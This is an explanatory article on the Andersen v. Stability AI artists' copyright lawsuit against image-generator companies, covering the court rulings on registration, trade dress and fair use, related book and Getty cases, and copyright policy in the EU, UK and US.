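A German case shows another gap. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from a stock library whose terms prohibited automated access. According to Rendle and colleagues, a Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out. Kneschke appealed. A company that later downloaded the pictures for a commercial product would still have to respect opt-outs, but a research organisation could already have built the index. This resembles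 the loophole Ortiz wanted Congress to close.

The EU may yet change its rules. The Commission opened a consultation on AI and copyright in September 2026, The Brussels Times reported in *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The EU's highest court also has its first case on generative AI and copyright, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. But in November the court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, urged the judges not to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

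The British government planned to adopt an opt-out rule. Only 3% of the 11,520 responses to its consultation supported the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Many responses followed campaigners' template letters, so the 3% is a better measure of how well artists organised than of public opinion. In March 2026, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced that opt-out was no longer the preferred option. The government chose no replacement and decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

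Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) notes that companies therefore still need a licence to copy protected works for commercial AI training in the UK. That is roughly the rule McKernan wants, but companies can avoid it by training in a country with looser laws. In October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs a committee of MPs, had to ask the government which minister was responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also complained that ministers had not yet said what regulation they intended.

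In the United States, artists got some support from the Copyright Office, which advises Congress. In May 2025 it released a pre-publication version of a report on AI training. Thomas Sullivan, a lawyer and panellist in *A Thousand Times No*, explained that the Office found opt-out inconsistent with the basic principle that using someone's intellectual property requires their consent. But the report did not change the law, and the Office has not asked Congress to require opt-in. Its director, Shira Perlmutter, told senators in May 2026 that legislation on training might be premature while courts were still applying fair use (Donaldson, 2026, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*). Senator Thom Tillis worried that waiting for the courts could leave copyright owners with a narrower law than Congress intended.

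Perlmutter was keener on helping owners learn whether a company had trained on their work. She called this a "critically important goal" and the proposed TRAIN Act a creative way to achieve it, according to ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026). The bill would let copyright owners use the courts to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they trained on. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in January 2026, but Congress had not passed it by late November. It would help artists find out whether their work was used, which is a problem under both opt-in and opt-out, but it would not require companies to ask first or to pay. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that other proposals would make companies liable for training on at least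 some copyrighted material, which is nearer to what Ortiz requested.

The White House says that training on copyrighted material is legal. In March 2026 it asked Congress to leave the question of fair use to the courts, but suggested letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. That would remove an obstacle for freelancers who want to bargain as a group. But the system would be voluntary, and a company that expects to win on fair use has little reason to buy a licence.

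## What the lawsuit against the image-generator companies has tested

McKernan, Andersen and Ortiz sued in a federal court in San Francisco on 13 January 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) named Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and that November they added Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion. OpenAI is not a defendant. The case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, is a proposed class action, which means the artists want to represent everyone in their position. The judge, William Orrick, has not yet decided whether they may. Fortune (2023) reported that the artists are seeking damages and a court order to stop companies from exploiting artists' work without consent.

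Nearly four years later, Orrick has not decided whether the training was legal. His main rulings so far have been on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. The artists' defeats have settled more than their victories, because dismissing a claim for good generally means that it would fail even if the artists proved everything they allege, while letting one proceed is not a finding that a company did anything wrong.

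### Fitting the complaints into the law

No US law requires consent, credit and compensation as such, so the lawyers had to translate the artists' grievances into existing legal claims. Consent was the easiest to translate, because copying a protected painting without permission infringes copyright unless an exception such as fair use applies.

Credit was harder to litigate. The lawyers relied partly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to remove information such as the artist's name or signature from a work when they know this will help someone infringe copyright. They also sued over the companies' use of artists' names, first under California's right of publicity and later under the Lanham Act, the US trademark law, which bars falsely suggesting that someone endorses a product.

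The artists seek compensation mainly through damages, which the court can award if they prove infringement. They also sued for unjust enrichment, arguing that the companies had profited unfairly by using their works. Orrick dismissed that claim because federal copyright law already covers the use of copyrighted works and overrides state-law claims for the same thing. An artist who cannot sue for copyright infringement therefore usually cannot recover the same money through a state-law claim.

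Orrick rejected the claim for missing credit in 2024. He followed another judge, Jon Tigar, who had held in a case about GitHub's coding assistant that the DMCA applies only when someone removes the information from an identical copy. Under that rule, leaving McKernan's signature off a generated picture that merely resembles a McKernan painting does not count as removing it. Orrick admitted that the question was unsettled, and a Texas court had ruled the other way. Even a win would have given the artists less than they wanted, because the DMCA protects credit information already on a work but does not require a company to name the people whose pictures it trained on.

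### What Orrick dismissed and what he let through

In the *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Orrick called the original complaint "defective in numerous respects" and dismissed nearly all of it, mostly with permission to try again. He let only one claim proceed, Andersen's claim that Stability AI had copied her registered works to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI disputed the facts but did not argue that the claim was badly pleaded. Andersen had not listed which of her registered pictures the company used, but she had found some by searching for her name on a website that indexes LAION's data. Orrick thought this was enough, given that LAION had collected five billion images.

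The artists had also argued that every generated picture infringes copyright, because the generator makes it entirely from what it took from training images. They undermined this argument in their complaint by conceding that a generated picture was unlikely to be "a close match for any specific image in the training data". Orrick doubted that the argument could work unless a generated picture had some real similarity to a particular protected one. He also found it implausible that every training image was copyrighted.

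In Stable Diffusion Litigation's *Case updates*, the artists' lawyers called this ruling positive because their most important claim was on its way to trial. That was a reasonable description of the result for Andersen.

The amended complaint of November 2023 was 96 pages long, about twice the length of the original. It added seven artists, the "chef" and "teacher" experiments, and Nicholas Carlini's research on memorised pictures. It also alleged that anyone who trains on LAION-5B must first download the pictures, an allegation Judge Orrick called significant.

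He was much more receptive this time. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), he let copyright claims proceed against all four companies. Against Stability AI and Runway, which the artists say trained Stable Diffusion, the artists have roughly three theories:

- The companies infringed copyright when they copied the pictures for training.
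- The finished model is itself an infringing copy, because it contains the pictures in compressed form.
- Giving people the model therefore amounts to distributing the pictures.

DeviantArt did not train the model, so the case against it depends on whether the model contains the artists' works. Orrick said that a model might contain a work even if it stores it as mathematics, much as a videotape contains a film. DeviantArt replied that Carlini's team had found only 109 near-copies after testing 350,000 training images, about three in 10,000. The team had also picked the images that appeared most often in the data, which a model is most likely to memorise. Orrick declined to weigh the study before the parties had gathered evidence.

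DeviantArt's figures seriously weaken the theory that the model contains everyone's pictures. They affect the claim about training much less, because that claim requires only that a company downloaded a registered picture without permission.

On Saveri Law Firm's website, the artists' lawyers call the 2024 order a significant step forward and note that the court found their theory of compressed copies plausible. But plausibility is a low standard, and Orrick left open whether Stable Diffusion's occasional copies of training images are a glitch, as Stability AI says, or part of the design.

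In June 2025 the court ruled that Midjourney did not have to hand over training datasets other than LAION's, because the artists' copyright claims concerned only LAION, according to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The lawsuit may therefore reveal little about what else Midjourney trained on.

### McKernan's own claims

McKernan helped to start the lawsuit, but does not appear to be bringing any of the claims that Orrick has allowed to proceed.

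American artists own the copyright in a picture as soon as they make it, but they generally have to register it with the Copyright Office before they can sue over it. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Case Update Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) is by a longtime critic of this requirement, which does not apply to most foreign works. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their pictures. Their lawyers did not contest the point, and told Orrick at a hearing in July 2023 that they were not asserting copyright claims for either artist. Orrick dismissed those claims "with prejudice", so McKernan and Ortiz cannot bring them again. Williams is therefore wrong to report in *AI and Artists' IP* that all the artists had registered their work.

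McKernan lost the claim because the paintings were not registered with the Copyright Office. The dismissal did not depend on whether companies had copied them. The original complaint alleged that more than thirty of the paintings were in the training data, and Orrick accepted that the artists' searches made this plausible. A great many illustrators who post their work online have probably not registered it either.

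Ortiz registered certain works after the suit began, too late to use them against the original three companies. But Runway was not yet a defendant, so she could bring a copyright claim against it when the artists amended their complaint. Joseph Saveri Law Firm listed no registrations for McKernan in that complaint. The main copyright claims belong to Andersen, Gerald Brom, Adam Ellis, Julia Kaye, Gregory Manchess and Jingna Zhang, who all registered works before January 2023. Registration has also let Andersen and Zhang join a separate suit against Google, as their *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2024) shows.

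McKernan is not part of the Lanham Act claims either. Andersen, Brom, Kaye, Ortiz and Rutkowski bring those against Midjourney because their names were on a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles the generator could produce. David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, posted the list on Discord. The five artists say the list misled people into thinking they had endorsed the product. They also say Midjourney displayed users' pictures made with artists' names in a public showcase. McKernan's name was evidently not on Holz's list, even though it was a popular prompt on Midjourney.

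False endorsement depends on what Midjourney did with an artist's name, but it was users who typed the prompts. The artists had already told the court in 2023 that they were not basing their publicity claims on names that users entered in prompts. So the lawsuit barely addresses strangers using McKernan's name to make pictures, which is what first upset the artist.

McKernan also claimed that DeviantArt had broken its contract with its members. The site's terms gave it a licence to use members' art for the "sole purpose" of making the art available through its service, and it then adopted a generator trained partly on that art. Orrick found that DeviantArt had not scraped anything itself and that nothing in the terms stopped it from using someone else's software. He dismissed this claim for good in 2024, along with the claim about missing credit.

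The artists filed a second amended complaint that October. They dropped the claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment but kept the one for missing credit because Tigar had sent the question of identical copies to an appeals court, according to *Sarah Andersen plaintiffs file 2d amended complaint* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits. Unless the new complaint added another claim for McKernan, McKernan's only remaining claim is one that Orrick has already rejected.

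McKernan could still benefit if the other artists win. In the 2023 complaint, the lawyers asked for a court order on behalf of every US owner of copyright in a training image, registered or not. An order that stopped companies from training without permission would give McKernan much of what they want on consent. McKernan is much less likely to receive money. Orrick noted in 2024 that nobody disputed that artists without valid registrations cannot pursue copyright claims.

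### Why style is so hard to protect

The Lanham Act is also the closest the artists have come to protecting a style. Trademark law covers "trade dress", the distinctive look by which buyers recognise a product's maker, such as the shape of a bottle. The five artists argue that their recurring subjects and techniques work the same way. Brom's trade dress, for example, would be dark fantasy images in traditional media that combine classical realism with gothic and counterculture elements.

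Midjourney answered that these descriptions were far too broad. Orrick agreed that nobody can own "gritty fantasy paintings" but let the claim proceed, because the artists had described a combination of elements and alleged that Midjourney used their names to sell imitations of it. He acknowledged a leading treatise's view that courts have "almost uniformly said no" to trademark protection for an artist's style, but preferred to decide the point with all the evidence.

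The claim will probably be hard to win, and courts have good reasons to be wary of it. A law that let painters own their styles would apply to human imitators as well as to software. Most illustrators, including McKernan, could not work for long without using someone else's style. A narrower rule covering only companies that advertise imitations of living artists by name would avoid most of these problems. The false endorsement claim is already close to such a rule.

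### New pictures, old copies

Stability AI told the court that its software creates "entirely new and unique images", Fortune reported. The company argued in 2023 that the artists had not identified any generated picture that infringed their copyright, according to Williams. It added that, under the artists' theory, any work that refers to an earlier one would be an illegal derivative.

This is a strong reply to the claim that every output infringes, but it does not answer the claim about training, because the company made its copies before anyone generated a picture. If someone photocopied a whole book to write a new one, the originality of the new book would not show that the photocopying was legal. The artists made a similar point, and Orrick agreed that ordinary cases about whether two works look alike were of little help here.

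The companies therefore need a fair use defense for the training itself. Their best argument is that they used the pictures for a new purpose, to teach software general facts about images, and that the software does not give the public the originals. The artists reply that the generators compete with the people whose work the companies copied. Orrick declined to decide this in 2024, saying that fair use had to be tested on evidence.

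### What judges have said about books

Two other judges in Orrick's court ruled on fair use first, in June 2025, in cases about books. William Alsup held that the AI company Anthropic had made fair use of books when it trained language models on them, because the use was highly transformative. The authors argued that the models would produce an explosion of competing works, but Alsup held that competition from works that do not themselves infringe is not the kind of harm copyright law recognises, as *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by Midjourney's law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. McKernan's critics make a similar argument when they point out that human artists learn from each other.

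Two days later, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, but disagreed with Alsup about competition. He thought a company that copies books to flood the market with competing ones could often fail the fair use test. The authors suing Meta lost because they offered too little evidence that this was happening. Mondaq's *Gen AI Class Action Key Decisions and Trends in 2025* describes the court's rulings that year as conflicting, and none of them binds Orrick.

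Chhabria's reasoning would suit the artists much better. Someone who wants a fantasy book cover in Brom's style can now generate a usable one in seconds, which seems a more direct substitute than most machine-written books are for a particular novel. But the artists would need to prove the harm, and studies such as those of Pixiv and freelance job posts would help them more than one painter's accounts. The artists would also have to show that the harm came from the copying of their pictures, rather than from image generators in general.

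But Alsup sent the claim over Anthropic's pirated books to trial. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites and, the authors said, kept them in a permanent library whether or not it meant to train on them. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, and the court approved the deal in July 2026.

At that rate, 50 paintings would bring in $150,000, which explains why artists found the settlement encouraging. However, it does not show that AI companies have to pay for training. A settlement binds only the parties. This one concerned pirated copies, and Alsup had already held that the training was lawful. On his reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book and trained on it would have owed the authors nothing more. The settlement also covered only books with registered copyrights, so an author in McKernan's position would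 have received nothing.

Alsup's distinction is hard to apply to pictures on the web. Stability AI neither bought the images in LAION-5B nor got most of them from pirate libraries. Many were on pages where the artists had posted them publicly. Others were on blogs that had reposted them without permission, which is closer to piracy.

Judges in the same court are still hearing these arguments. In August 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and the trade group Chamber of Progress filed a joint brief supporting the developers in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, another case about language models. The court had scheduled a hearing for 30 October.

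### Other cases about images

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025. They say it trained on their works without a licence and can generate their characters, according to McKool Smith, a law firm that tracks AI cases. Copyright can protect a distinctive character, so the studios can compare a generated picture with the character it copies. McKernan's lawyers could not make that kind of comparison for most of the pictures people made using McKernan's name. The studios could therefore win their claims about generated pictures without helping artists whose complaint is about style.

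The photo agency Getty Images is also suing Stability AI in San Francisco. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let most of its claims proceed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). Getty's business is selling licences, which should make it easier to show what unlicensed copying cost it. Thompson scheduled a July 2027 hearing on motions that could decide the case and a January 2028 trial, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025). If those dates hold, she could rule on fair use for image training before Orrick does.

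### The timetable

The artists' copyright claims continue against all four companies, and their Lanham Act claims continue against Midjourney. The case now has no trial date, although some older accounts give 8 September 2026.

The artists asked for this year's delays. In February, Judge Orrick moved the summary judgment hearing from November 2026 to February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). In September, he gave the artists more time again, over Stability AI's opposition, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Opening expert reports are now due on 8 December 2026, and the hearing is set for 29 September 2027.

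At that hearing, Orrick will consider whether the artists can represent a class and whether the evidence is clear enough to decide any claims, perhaps including fair use, without a trial. "I do not expect to grant any further continuances," he wrote.
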